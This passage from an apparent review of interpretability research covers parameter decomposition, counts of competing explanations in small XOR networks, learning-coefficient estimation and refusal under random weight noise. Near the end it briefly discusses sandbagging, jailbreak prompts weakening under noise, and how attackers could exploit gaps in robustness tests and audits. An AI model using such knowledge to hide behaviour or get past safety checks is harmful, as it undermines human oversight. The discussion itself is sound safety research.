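Elhage and colleagues' network only stores and retrieves features, but networks can also compute more functions than they have neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues examined a network with 50 ReLU neurons that had to compute 100 functions, one per input, each equal to x + ReLU(x). The trained network used several neurons to compute each function, and each neuron contributed to several functions. If each neuron had served only one function, the network would have failed on the other 50.

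In theory, circuits can be packed much more densely. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a construction that fits 64 circuits into layers 21 neurons wide, provided that only one circuit runs at a time. Each circuit's weights form a rank-one matrix, which reads one direction and writes one direction. Groups of eight circuits share the neurons they start from or the neurons they write to, so the sum of all eight is also a rank-one matrix. The eight circuits therefore can't be distinguished from the form of that matrix, only from the inputs that use it.

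*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) therefore distinguishes overlap between features from overlap between circuits. In the triangle, the features overlap but each weight in W serves only one of them, which is why deleting a column worked so well. When circuits share weights, deleting individual weights causes the same problem as deleting neurons, which is a reason to be cautious about pruning studies of language models.

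### Looking for parts in parameter space

If the parts of a network are neither single weights nor neurons, they might be directions in parameter space, meaning patterns across many weights. Researchers have developed several methods to search for such directions.

Chrisman and colleagues' method, local loss landscape decomposition, uses degeneracy. If a network has many free directions over its whole training set, it should have even more for any single input, because that input leaves much of the network idle. For each input, the method measures how small changes in the weights would move the output towards or away from the output for another, randomly chosen input. It then learns a set of directions such that each measurement can be reconstructed from only a few of them.

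In Elhage and colleagues' network with five features and two neurons, the method found five directions, one per feature and nearly parallel to the true ones. It left 19% of the measurements unexplained, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference between features. In a network whose ten circuits shared weights, the method found all ten with an error of 6.4%. The coefficients recovered from them correlated with the true ones (r² = 0.92). Moving the weights along one direction changed mostly the outputs for the relevant inputs, even in a network with four hidden layers trained to square its inputs.

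Chrisman and colleagues also tried the method on one attention block of a language model with 8 million parameters, trained on children's stories. Many of the 100 directions had a recognizable role, such as continuing "Once upon" with "a", but the error was 40%. In one block of an image classifier, the error was 23%, and 40% of the directions were never used. The method also relies on the degeneracy of current networks. Chrisman and colleagues point out that future training techniques might pack circuits so tightly that the method stops working.

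Stochastic parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, and a small auxiliary network assigns each piece an importance between 0 and 1 for each input. The method multiplies every piece by a random number between its importance and 1, then trains the pieces and the importances together so that the output stays the same. A piece with importance 1 is always fully present, while a piece with importance 0 may be fully present, partly present or absent. A penalty keeps importances low, so a piece should have high importance only when the output depends on it.

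Testing many combinations matters because some pieces hide each other's effects. For instance, two pieces might push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. Removing both would change nothing, but removing only one would change the output, so the method should score both as important.

On networks with five features in two dimensions and 40 features in ten dimensions, the pieces matched the columns of W almost perfectly in direction and to within about 1% in length on average. When the researchers spread the 50-neuron network over two layers, the method still found each function's weights in both layers.

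The result for the original 50-neuron network was less clear. The method split the incoming weights into 100 parts, one per function, but it split the outgoing weights into 50 parts that were nearly all used together. An earlier method had split the same outgoing weights into about 100 parts. Bushnaq and colleagues did not know beforehand which result to expect, and they attribute the earlier one to a badly chosen setting. Their own method also gives roughly one part per function if the penalty on importance is too strong, but it then reproduces the network's outputs less accurately. The number of parts therefore depended on the method and its tuning, even in a 50-neuron network built for testing.

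### Decomposing a small language model

The latest version that Bushnaq and colleagues describe, adversarial parameter decomposition, still removes pieces at random, but it also searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal changes the output most. It then trains the decomposition to withstand that removal. The researchers applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces in all, and about 205 of them, or 2%, at each position in a text.

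The pieces often span several of the network's visible components. For example, the decomposition attributed previous-word attention to a pair of pieces with substantial weight in several attention heads, although a single head had appeared to be responsible. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed attention to recent words in every head where that attention had been strong or moderate. A study that ranked heads one at a time would have attributed most of the behaviour to one head.

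The decomposition is only a rough account of the model. The model's loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94 when only the pieces with nonzero importance remain. During training, the model had already reached a loss of 2.94 about 12% of the way through. A longer adversarial search also finds removals that change the output much more. The divergence between the original and altered outputs is 0.83 after 20 search steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Some combinations of pieces rated unimportant therefore have a large effect when they are removed together.

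A bracket-closing example shows how much the size of a location depends on the test. Given the text "< u , v", the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to the closing bracket ">". Fourteen pieces are enough to predict the bracket when all the others are removed, but they fail completely when an adversary can choose how much of each other piece to leave in. For a slightly shorter prompt, the researchers selected a set of 162 pieces under adversarial removal.

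Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a behaviour by hand. They found a piece that was active almost only after the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, and changed its output so that the model would complete the emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but low-rank fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. Fine-tuning on only ten examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit on nearby text, but more elsewhere. The researchers chose this behaviour because it seemed to have a few dedicated pieces, which makes it a favourable case for editing by hand.

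The decomposition also changes from run to run. The researchers repeated it on the same model with different random seeds and matched each piece to its nearest counterpart. They then measured the similarity of each pair on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The average was 0.52 for the directions that pieces read and 0.48 for those they write, compared with about 0.13 for untrained pieces. For whole rank-one pieces, it was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained ones. The runs agreed far more than expected by chance, but they did not find the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have a whole space of equally faithful decompositions.

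The method's own definition allows competing explanations. In the earlier example, a network outputs the larger of two identical positive signals. Labeling the first signal important and the second unimportant meets every requirement, because the second can be removed to any degree without changing the output. Swapping the labels works equally well.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

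In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations pass the usual tests when a researcher can check them all. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They then tried the two main strategies for explaining a network.

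The first strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible sub-network with the rest of the network removed, and found that 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they listed every way of labelling its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activity. They found 536 labellings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all.

A neuron can have several labels because its activity takes more than two values. Suppose it outputs 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. The neuron computes OR if a researcher counts everything above 0.5 as "true", and AND if the threshold is 1.5.

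The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. XOR can be computed by taking "A or B", taking "A and B", and outputting 1 when the first is true and the second is false. To test whether a neuron carries "A or B", the experimenter replaces its value with the one it takes on another pair of inputs, then makes the same replacement in the algorithm. The alignment is perfect if the network and the algorithm give the same output for every combination of inputs. For only two candidate algorithms, Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each algorithm.

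The ambiguity is easier to see in a second XOR network of the same size. Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain depth and found that four aligned perfectly with this network, in 12 placements in total. For one formula, the middle neuron in the first hidden layer had to carry "not both", but either of the other two in that layer could carry "A or B". The first strategy gave 59 circuits and 114,230 labellings for the same network.

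The large counts somewhat overstate the number of distinct explanations. The circuit test checks only sufficiency, and two circuits count separately even if one is the other with an unneeded connection added. Many labellings describe the same activity with different thresholds. The alignment test is stricter because it intervenes on intermediate steps, and it reduced the number of explanations in the second network from over 100,000 to 12. Better tests can therefore remove most of the ambiguity, but this one did not identify a single explanation.

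Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit labellings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. These counts are lower bounds, because the researchers searched only the sparser circuits and did not consider gates spread over several neurons.

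Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations per gate, up to four gates. Beyond four, the number did not change significantly. Training to a lower loss made little difference. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of labellings from 107,000 to 285,000.

### One function, many internal geometries

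The competing explanations in the XOR networks all describe one fixed set of weights. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) instead vary the weights while keeping the function fixed. They study what happens to the network's representational geometry, the pattern of similarities between its hidden activity for different inputs. Neuroscientists and AI researchers often use this pattern to infer what a network computes.

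A small example shows why the inference can fail. Suppose a network has one hidden neuron, whose activity is 1 for input P, 1 for input Q and 0 for input R. We measure the similarity between two inputs by multiplying their activities at each neuron and adding the products, which gives 1 for P and Q and 0 for Q and R. Now add a second neuron with activities 0, 3 and 3, and give it an outgoing weight of zero. The network's output doesn't change, but the similarity between Q and R rises to 9 while that between P and Q stays at 1, so Q is now more similar to R than to P.

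Theiss and colleagues prove that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of function-preserving changes affects hidden activity only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. They can therefore split the geometry into an essential part, which comes from features needed to compute the function, and an auxiliary part, which comes from features that cancel out or do not reach the output, like the second neuron in the example.

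The essential features are more favorable to localization because every equivalent network must represent each of them in at least one neuron, though possibly copied or rescaled. A ReLU network may instead use a feature's mirror image, which is active on the other side of the same boundary. But a feature may be spread over several copies, and auxiliary features may make it hard to identify.

The auxiliary part can dominate completely in a wide enough network. For ReLU and similar neurons, the range of similarity scores that one function can produce against any fixed reference grows with the number of neurons until it reaches a limit that is the same for every function. If the test inputs are few compared with their dimension, as is common with images, the correlation can come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 for any reference geometry. With ten such inputs, 44 neurons beyond the minimum are enough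 to reach the full range. A network can also match another network's geometry arbitrarily closely while computing a different function. In principle, then, an auditor would learn little about a suspect model's behaviour just from finding that its internal geometry matched a trusted model's.

These results concern which networks exist, and training may favour some of them. Theiss and colleagues show that, under a condition on the network's width and features, choosing the equivalent network with the smallest sum of squared weights removes the auxiliary part. This choice also gives each essential feature a share of the geometry that reflects its contribution to the output. Under one further condition, the resulting geometry is unique and does not change with width. Weight decay pushes training towards this minimum but does not guarantee reaching it.

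Selecting the smallest weights gives each function a unique geometry, but a task can still have several solutions. Theiss and colleagues trained networks with two ReLU neurons on XOR and found six solutions in two families. The two families gave the same outputs on the four training inputs but different outputs elsewhere, and their geometries were almost uncorrelated.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

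Some philosophers and interpretability researchers would accept several explanations as long as each is useful, a pragmatic view that Méloux and colleagues themselves set out. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. A similar dispute arose in interpretability after Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that an intervention can work by activating a pathway the network does not normally use. Wu and colleagues, whose method was a target of the criticism, replied in 2024 that its explanations still predicted and controlled the model's behaviour.

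The pragmatic reply works for switching off a behaviour in the present model, which does not require a unique location. It is much weaker when the goal is to protect a behaviour. In the second XOR network, one explanation places "A or B" in the first neuron and another places it in the third. Both make the same predictions about the current network's outputs, but they imply freezing different neurons. An engineer who erased the function from one neuron could not infer from either explanation that it was gone from the other. Explanations that make the same predictions about the current model can therefore stop being equivalent once someone changes the weights.

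Finding a unique explanation requires stricter criteria. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an otherwise valid one. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for everything it leaves out, or to pass several independent kinds of tests. Adversarial parameter decomposition moves toward such criteria by requiring that the pieces it leaves out be removable in any combination, but its results still vary between runs.

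Complete robustness to such removals may also be the wrong goal. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that an adversary can combine tiny amounts of noise from idle circuits to change the output, so a strict test would reject explanations most people would accept. They propose requiring robustness only to the removals and inputs a user of the explanation is likely to need. This standard is reasonable for someone editing a model in good faith, but it gives less assurance against an attacker, who would search for the rare combinations it ignores.

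### Whether the results carry over to large models

In the tiny networks, the number of explanations increased with width and decreased with the number of tasks. A large language model has far more neurons and performs far more tasks. Méloux and colleagues varied width and the number of tasks separately, so their results do not show which effect would be stronger in such a model.

The researchers also ran one larger experiment, training a network with two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits, so the whole network has at least that many if the earlier layers contain any valid circuit. The experiment offers limited help, though, because the researchers could enumerate circuits only in the last few layers, which they had deliberately made about as small as the XOR networks.

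Some researchers expect harder tasks to have fewer solutions. This would help explain why large networks trained on different data often develop similar internal representations. Theiss and colleagues reply that the number of solutions need not shrink if networks grow along with their tasks, as they arguably do in practice. On their account, the similarity must come partly from how training selects among solutions.

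The evidence from real language models so far favours the view that a network can be explained in more than one way. GPT-2 small contains two largely separate sub-networks that can each pick the right name in a sentence, and two decompositions of the 67-million-parameter model agree only partly. That partial agreement could be due to an imperfect method as well as to the model really having more than one valid set of parts, because the decomposition does not reproduce the model exactly. Neither experiment examined a safety property, and both models are tiny by current standards.

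Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the ambiguity disappears in larger models needs to show why. Enumerating all the alternatives is impossible at that scale, so showing this would require a mathematical argument or sampling.

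## Sampling parameter settings near a trained model

Researchers can randomly sample parameter settings near those of a large trained model and test each one. A setting that leaves the model's predictions almost unchanged is evidence of degeneracy, while one that changes them shows that a different function lies nearby. Studies of the learning coefficient concentrate on settings that preserve the predictions. More recent studies look for settings that change them, especially ones that make the model better at some task. A smaller group of studies adds noise to the parameters of safety-trained chat models and counts how often the models still refuse.

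### Estimating the learning coefficient

The learning coefficient λ depends on the volume of near-optimal parameter settings, which nobody can measure directly in a model with millions of weights. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) instead estimate λ from an average over sampled settings.

Their procedure starts at the trained weights w* and takes many small steps. Each step combines a push towards lower loss on a small batch of data, a pull back towards w*, and random noise on every weight:

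change in w = (ε/2) · [−nβ · ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise of variance ε

Here L is the average loss, ∇L is its gradient, n is the number of training examples, ε is the step size, γ is the strength of the pull, and β is 1/log n. Because of the noise, the weights keep wandering through nearby settings and spend more time at those with low loss. This method is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The researcher discards the early steps, averages the loss over the rest and computes

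estimated λ = nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

With 10,000 examples, nβ is about 1,086. If the loss rises as w² along some direction, the samples spread out until that direction adds an average of 1/2,172 to the loss. Multiplying this by nβ gives a contribution of 1/2. If the loss rises as w⁴, the direction is flatter near the minimum and contributes 1/4. A free direction contributes 0 because moving along it adds no loss. When the directions do not interact, the estimate is the sum of these contributions.

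Lau and colleagues found the estimator accurate on deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, whose true λ is known from theory. They also trained the image classifier ResNet18 and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimated λ and improved accuracy on new images, even though most runs reached almost zero training loss.

### Stages of training

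In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the estimate throughout the training of two models. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters, and the other was a 50,000-parameter transformer that had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. They marked a stage boundary wherever the estimate briefly levelled off, then checked whether the model had changed between boundaries.

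The language model had five stages:

| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which word-piece tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | Common longer phrases, using word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Attention to the previous word-piece, the first half of the induction circuit |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, which complete the circuit |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

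The estimate depends only on the loss, so it detected these changes without anyone specifying what to look for. It did not identify the heads involved, which Hoogland and colleagues found with separate measurements designed for induction circuits.

The regression model became less reliable outside its training distribution as it became more degenerate, so a fall in λ is not necessarily an improvement. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its estimated λ dropped sharply and its predictions on typical inputs kept improving, but it became worse at learning from unusually large inputs. Many weights in its final normalization layer went to zero, so the output stopped depending on many parameters. Hoogland and colleagues think this partly explains the drop in λ.

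Hoogland and colleagues describe these as two case studies and do not claim that changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure. They expect only large developments to appear as separate stages. They applied the estimator throughout training, although λ is strictly defined only at a local minimum of the loss. They report that the estimates were stable when the pull towards w* was strong enough.

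### Comparing geometry with a known circuit

If researchers could also use geometry to identify which components perform a task, they could search for mechanisms automatically instead of testing them by hand. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested this idea in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters and 154 public checkpoints, or snapshots from training. Each of its 16 layers has eight attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 components.

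The task was to predict the next closing bracket in a nested string. Pythia-1B's top prediction was the correct bracket at 59.5% of the scored positions. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also legal. Among the four types of closing bracket, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

Ji and colleagues first identified the circuit by intervention, without using geometry. They removed components one at a time, then restored them to a damaged model until it recovered 80% of its original preference for the right bracket. They then used further tests to assign roles to 26 components. Some track which brackets are open, for example, and others identify the type of closing bracket required. Deleting the pattern of activity that tracks open brackets reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while deleting random patterns of the same size left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

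To study the geometry, they added random noise to one component's weights at a time, in proportion to the weights' typical size, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For small noise, the average change depends on the Fisher trace, which adds up how steeply the predictions change along every direction in the component's weights. A high Fisher trace means the data constrain the component tightly.

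In the final model, ranking the 144 components by estimated λ gave roughly the same order as ranking them by the effect of removing them, with a rank correlation of 0.64. Ji and colleagues then tested whether geometry and causal effect change together during training. For each component, they correlated the change in Fisher trace between adjacent checkpoints with the change in the effect of removing it, after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The median correlation was 0.51, and 97% of components had a positive correlation.

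However, most of this agreement reflects a trend shared across the model. Replacing a component's own causal effect with the median effect of all components gave almost the same correlation, 0.50. The correlation was 0.56 for components in the circuit and 0.49 for those outside it, so it hardly distinguishes the two groups. A researcher could use the measure to see when the model is changing, but would have trouble finding the components responsible.

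Another, much more specific measure was how sharply the predictions respond when a component's output is scaled slightly up or down. It had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of removing the component. But scaling an output is itself a mild form of ablation, so this result is closer to agreement between two interventions than to agreement between geometry and an intervention.

The measure closest to λ counts how many directions in a component's weights are constrained. Changes in this count correlated with causal effect at 0.47 for components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for those inside, which a researcher would most want to find. Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components became more influential by growing stronger along directions that were already constrained, which doesn't change the count.

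The count also grew by a factor of about 16 between two measurement settings that differed a hundredfold in strictness. Bushnaq and colleagues had left the choice of cutoff as an open problem, and the Pythia-1B data show no natural cutoff.

The eight attention heads in the first layer are redundant, so removing them all does far more damage than removing them one at a time would in total. The sum of their Fisher traces correlated with the sum of the separate effects (0.71) but not with the effect of removing all eight (0.03). So perturbing the weights of one component at a time misses redundancy, just as ablating one component at a time does.

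Second, Ji and colleagues mixed weights from different checkpoints to find out what makes a component's geometry change. They attributed only 21% of the change in the Fisher trace to the component's own weights, 44% to later parts of the network, and 35% to earlier parts. How tightly a component is constrained therefore depends largely on the rest of the network.

The study covers one model and one synthetic task. When Ji and colleagues used brackets from natural text, for which they had not identified a circuit, the final model's correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.16. The correlations also depend on how the noise is scaled. Adding noise of the same absolute size to every weight, instead of noise proportional to typical weight size, raised the two correlations to 0.86 and 0.56.

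### How far the sampler moves the weights

Ji and colleagues also checked whether the standard estimator stays close to the trained model. They defined a region in which predictions are preserved, strictly limiting how much the model's probabilities, loss and accuracy could change. They ran SGLD on five components and on the whole model at four checkpoints, with two runs each. With the standard software library's settings, the weights moved by about three or seven times their typical size, depending on the step size. None of the 48 runs ended inside the region.

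The estimates of λ were not meaningful. At the smaller step size, at least 21 of 24 were negative, which is impossible for a quantity that describes how volume shrinks. The sampler had in effect trained the model on the test batch and found settings with lower loss than the starting point.

Ji and colleagues had also applied the sampler to every checkpoint with a much weaker push towards low loss. The final model's loss instead rose from 1.38 to 10.56, about what uniform guessing among all 50,304 word-pieces would give (10.83), so the samples mainly reflected the effects of noise destroying the model. With the push removed completely, so that the weights moved almost entirely at random, the loss was 11.59.

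Keeping the sampler within the region required strengthening the pull towards the trained weights to about 700,000, compared with 100 in the standard settings. At that strength, the pull overwhelms the influence of the loss, so the samples contain almost no information about the landscape. Ji and colleagues instead drew Gaussian noise directly and checked whether each draw stayed in the region. With noise at 2.5% of typical weight size, all 256 draws did so for 99.96% of the component–checkpoint pairs they tested. With noise at 20%, this was true for only 52% of pairs.

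Within the region, the loss was almost exactly quadratic. The correction for flatter or steeper shapes was a median of 0.03% of the estimate, so ordinary curvature gave nearly the same answer as the full calculation. In small networks that learned modular addition, by contrast, Cullen and colleagues found that average curvature could not substitute for λ. Ji and colleagues did not test the much smaller models in which Hoogland and colleagues found stages, so those results may still hold. But anyone applying the estimator to a large model now needs to report how far the samples moved.

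Noise in measuring the loss is a separate problem. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, studies a related estimator based on how much the loss varies between sampled settings. Researchers evaluate each setting on a small batch of data, so the loss varies even when the weights stay the same. Cai evaluated each setting several times to estimate this noise, then subtracted it. In five small networks trained on handwritten digits, the noise accounted for 77.5% of the raw measurement at epoch 40 (40 passes through the data). The raw measurement fell between epochs 40 and 100 in all five networks, whereas the corrected one dipped in mid-training and then rose, a turning point that the raw measurement did not show.

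Cai also shows why mid-training checkpoints are difficult. If the loss is a straight slope with no curvature, the standard estimator gives a negative number, because the samples move downhill, and the variance-based one gives a positive number of the same size. Both numbers depend on how far the researcher lets the samples travel.

### Reading dead directions without sampling

Even a perfect estimate of λ does not identify the free directions, because it is a single number. *Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) finds them one at a time in a fixed checkpoint. A small movement along a dead direction has no effect on the output to leading order. The method uses the layer's activations and gradients to locate candidate directions, then moves the weights along each one and measures how quickly the model's sensitivity grows.

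The growth rate shows how flat the direction is. If doubling the distance multiplies the sensitivity by 4, the loss behaves like w⁴ and the direction contributes 1/4 to λ. If it multiplies the sensitivity by 16, the loss behaves like w⁶ and the contribution is 1/6. If the sensitivity stays at zero, the direction is a symmetry of the architecture. The method can therefore distinguish these symmetries from degeneracy that arises in training, for example when a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have both collapsed.

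The dead directions that Shirodkar found in a fine-tuned vision transformer were all architectural symmetries, but a similar network trained from scratch had developed a genuinely dead neuron in a compressed layer. Such directions also need not line up with individual weights. In one transformer block, theory predicted an exponent of 2 on Shirodkar's scale, which corresponds to w⁴. Following the true direction gave 1.95, while scanning along a single coordinate gave 1.26, so a search through the weights one by one would have misjudged the degeneracy.

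The method works only where a clear dead direction has formed, meaning a direction in which the parameters can change without affecting what the network does. Some optimizers leave this structure too diffuse to detect. Even when the method finds dead directions, a researcher trying to locate a behaviour needs the directions that change it.

### Better models a short distance away

Yulu Gan and Phillip Isola looked for directions that change behaviour by adding noise to all of a model's weights at once and testing the results. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, define the solution density as the probability that a randomly perturbed model beats the original by at least a margin m:

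δ(m) = P[ s(θ + noise) ≥ s(θ) + m ]

Here θ is the trained setting and s is the score on a task. The noise on each weight is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.001. If 50 of 1,000 perturbed models gain at least five percentage points, δ is 0.05 for that margin.

They measured this density on arithmetic and mathematics problems in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and it rose steadily with model size. Small models were near a local peak, where almost any change to their parameters made them worse. Larger models had many better settings nearby, which Gan and Isola call a thicket. Random search failed completely on models without pretraining.

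Different perturbations helped with different tasks. Gan and Isola tested 500 perturbed models on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. They ranked the models on each task, then subtracted the average correlation between the rankings from 1. A score of 0 means that the models rank in the same order on every task, and a score of 1 means that the rankings are unrelated. The score rose with model size, and Gan and Isola concluded that the perturbed models are specialists. A score near 1 alone does not show that gains on one task come at the expense of another, which would require negative correlations.

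They then turned random search into a training method. It draws up to 5,000 perturbed models, keeps the 50 that do best on a small set of examples, and takes a vote among their answers to each new question. With the same amount of computation, this mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods, although the voting requires running 50 models for each answer instead of one. Some of the gain was superficial. On school mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter model gained 19.0 percentage points from putting answers in the required format and 12.3 from solving problems it had previously got wrong.

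If this picture is right, many functions that differ in useful ways lie within a distance that later training could easily cover.

### Gains without changing the weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* but found that the gains did not depend on nearby experts in parameter space. They first restricted the noise to smaller parts of the model. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct originally scored 66.6%. Perturbing all the weights and voting raised the score to 90.8%. Perturbing any single component of the first layer alone recovered at least 85% of that gain.

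They then left the weights unchanged and made each model by adding to the score of each possible word-piece its own fixed random number, which made some word-pieces slightly more likely and others less. Selection and voting worked as before. On competition mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%. Perturbing the weights reached 74.7% with the same number of draws. In a larger comparison across 28 combinations of model and task, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22, and each was better on three.

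Voting explains much of the effect. When Dufour and colleagues sampled 50 answers from the original model and took the most common one, they reached 77.7% on the same mathematics problems. Selecting good perturbations mattered more for weak models, whose unfiltered answers are often wrong.

They also explain why noise in so many places has a similar effect. A small change anywhere in the network shifts the output scores roughly in proportion to the size of the change. This linear approximation correctly predicted 89.7% of the changes in the model's top choice of word-piece at the noise level Gan and Isola used, but only 25.3% at six times that level.

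This is strong evidence against using the size of the gains to argue for a thicket of experts. It does not refute the finding that density increases with model size, because density is a property of single perturbed models, without voting. Dufour and colleagues accept that useful structure may exist near the trained weights, and they tested language models only up to 7 billion parameters. Their result also suggests that a behaviour can respond to changes in almost any part of a network, so if noise in one layer improves arithmetic, that does not show that arithmetic is located there.

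### Wide and narrow behaviours

A third proposed explanation for why random search finds some behaviours and not others comes from *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that a pretrained model already has most of the abilities that fine-tuning seems to add, and needs only a small adjustment to use them. They trained one vector per layer and added it to that layer's activations for every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, average accuracy was 74.6% with this method, 74.5% with ordinary low-rank fine-tuning and 62.0% for the original models.

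They then measured how precise the vector has to be for nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language or copying the input. At least 90% of the gain remained when they scaled the vector to between 0.80 and 1.34 times its trained length, or rotated it by up to 34 degrees. They also trained the vector for each behaviour several times from different random seeds. The worst point on the straight line between two of the resulting vectors kept a median of 99% of the gain, so the separate runs had reached one connected region.

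Under this account, a random perturbation produces an expert when it lands in such a region, so behaviours with wider regions should be easier to find. Gröger and colleagues drew 300 perturbed models for each combination of model and behaviour. They found experts for 17% of the behaviours whose regions were in the widest quarter and for none of those in the narrowest quarter. In the eight models where the search found any experts, the correlation between width and expert density was 0.43.

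The correlation is moderate, and the width refers to changes in activations, while the search changes weights. Still, the result suggests that density depends on the particular behaviour as well as the model. If so, a high density of arithmetic experts would be weak evidence of how many nearby settings refuse harmful requests.

### Random noise in safety-trained models

None of the studies of learning coefficients, thickets or wide regions described above measured a safety behaviour. The closest they come is a short discussion of sandbagging, which is when a model performs worse than it could. Noise might improve a sandbagging model by disrupting whatever holds it back. Gan and Isola reject this as an explanation for their results, partly because the gains also appear in OLMo-3, whose training data and methods are public and include no intentional sandbagging. Any conclusion drawn from these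 studies about refusal, hazardous knowledge or hidden goals is an inference.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), however, tested directly how random perturbation affects refusal. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, they added noise to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. They drew a random direction, scaled it to match the size of the weights in each layer, and moved the model along it in steps, up to half the size of the weights either way. At each step they gave the model 80 harmful requests and, like Wei and colleagues, detected refusals by key phrases.

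All four models kept refusing harmful requests within a region around the trained weights, which Peng and colleagues call a safety basin, and abruptly stopped refusing outside it. Performance on ordinary tasks instead peaked at the trained weights and declined gradually with distance.

Measuring the basin's size can rank models differently from testing only the original models. On a larger set of 520 harmful requests, Llama 2 failed slightly less often than Llama 3 (0.19% against 0.38%), but Llama 3 had the higher average safety across the perturbed models. Unlike plain requests, existing jailbreak prompts, which attackers design to get around refusals, became much less successful under slight noise. In these models, then, the refusals were more stable than the known ways of defeating them. Peng and colleagues note that attackers could respond by designing prompts that work on many perturbed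 models at once.

Counting refusal phrases is a crude test. Peng and colleagues found that a model without safety training sometimes repeated its instructions, and the test counted this as refusal. A badly damaged model could also produce text that contains neither a refusal nor useful help, although Peng and colleagues report that the perturbed models still wrote fluently when they stopped refusing.

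Peng and colleagues found that performance peaks at the trained weights, while Gan and Isola found better models nearby, but the two studies differ in scale and purpose. Peng and colleagues took 20 steps across the whole range, each about 5% of the size of the weights, to see the overall shape of performance along a few directions. Gan and Isola used fine noise and searched hundreds of draws for the exceptions that performed better than the trained model.

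Later studies use the safety basin as a standard test. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses it to compare methods for restoring refusal to fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models, and reports that its own method gave a wider and deeper basin. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) averages over 100 random directions, whereas Peng and colleagues used three after finding that more made little difference.

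The number of directions sampled limits what such a test can establish. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025), which builds on the safety basin, uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard way to bound a proportion from a count. If a model refuses in all 100 random draws, a one-sided version of that calculation gives 95% confidence that it would fail in fewer than 3% of possible draws. With only three draws, all refusals, the upper bound is 63%.

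Sampling with random noise can estimate how common failures are, but an attacker needs only one, and even a very large number of draws would reveal little about a particular dangerous direction. In a model with 7 billion weights, noise of 0.001 on each weight moves the model a total distance of about 84. Because that movement is spread over so many dimensions, it typically moves the model only 0.001 along any direction chosen in advance. An update of length 1 in a harmful direction would go a thousand times further along it, even though the update is 84 times shorter overall.

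Some evidence suggests that the basin is much narrower in certain directions. *AsFT* (2025) compared the direction from an unaligned model to its aligned version with a direction associated with harmful fine-tuning. The model stayed safe much further along the first direction than along the second. The two were almost perpendicular, so the harmful direction did not simply undo the alignment training. Gröger and colleagues found a similar unevenness for harmless behaviours. A push kept half its effect when rotated by up to 50 degrees, but for traits such as language or persona, the limit was 26 degrees when they rotated it towards the push for another trait.

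The safety basin also doesn't show where in the model refusal is located. Peng and colleagues perturbed all the layers together, and they would have seen a basin whether refusal depended on a few robust components or on many weights throughout the model. A more direct test would be to perturb components individually and in groups while measuring refusal and ordinary performance.

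## Pruning studies: removing weights and watching safety change

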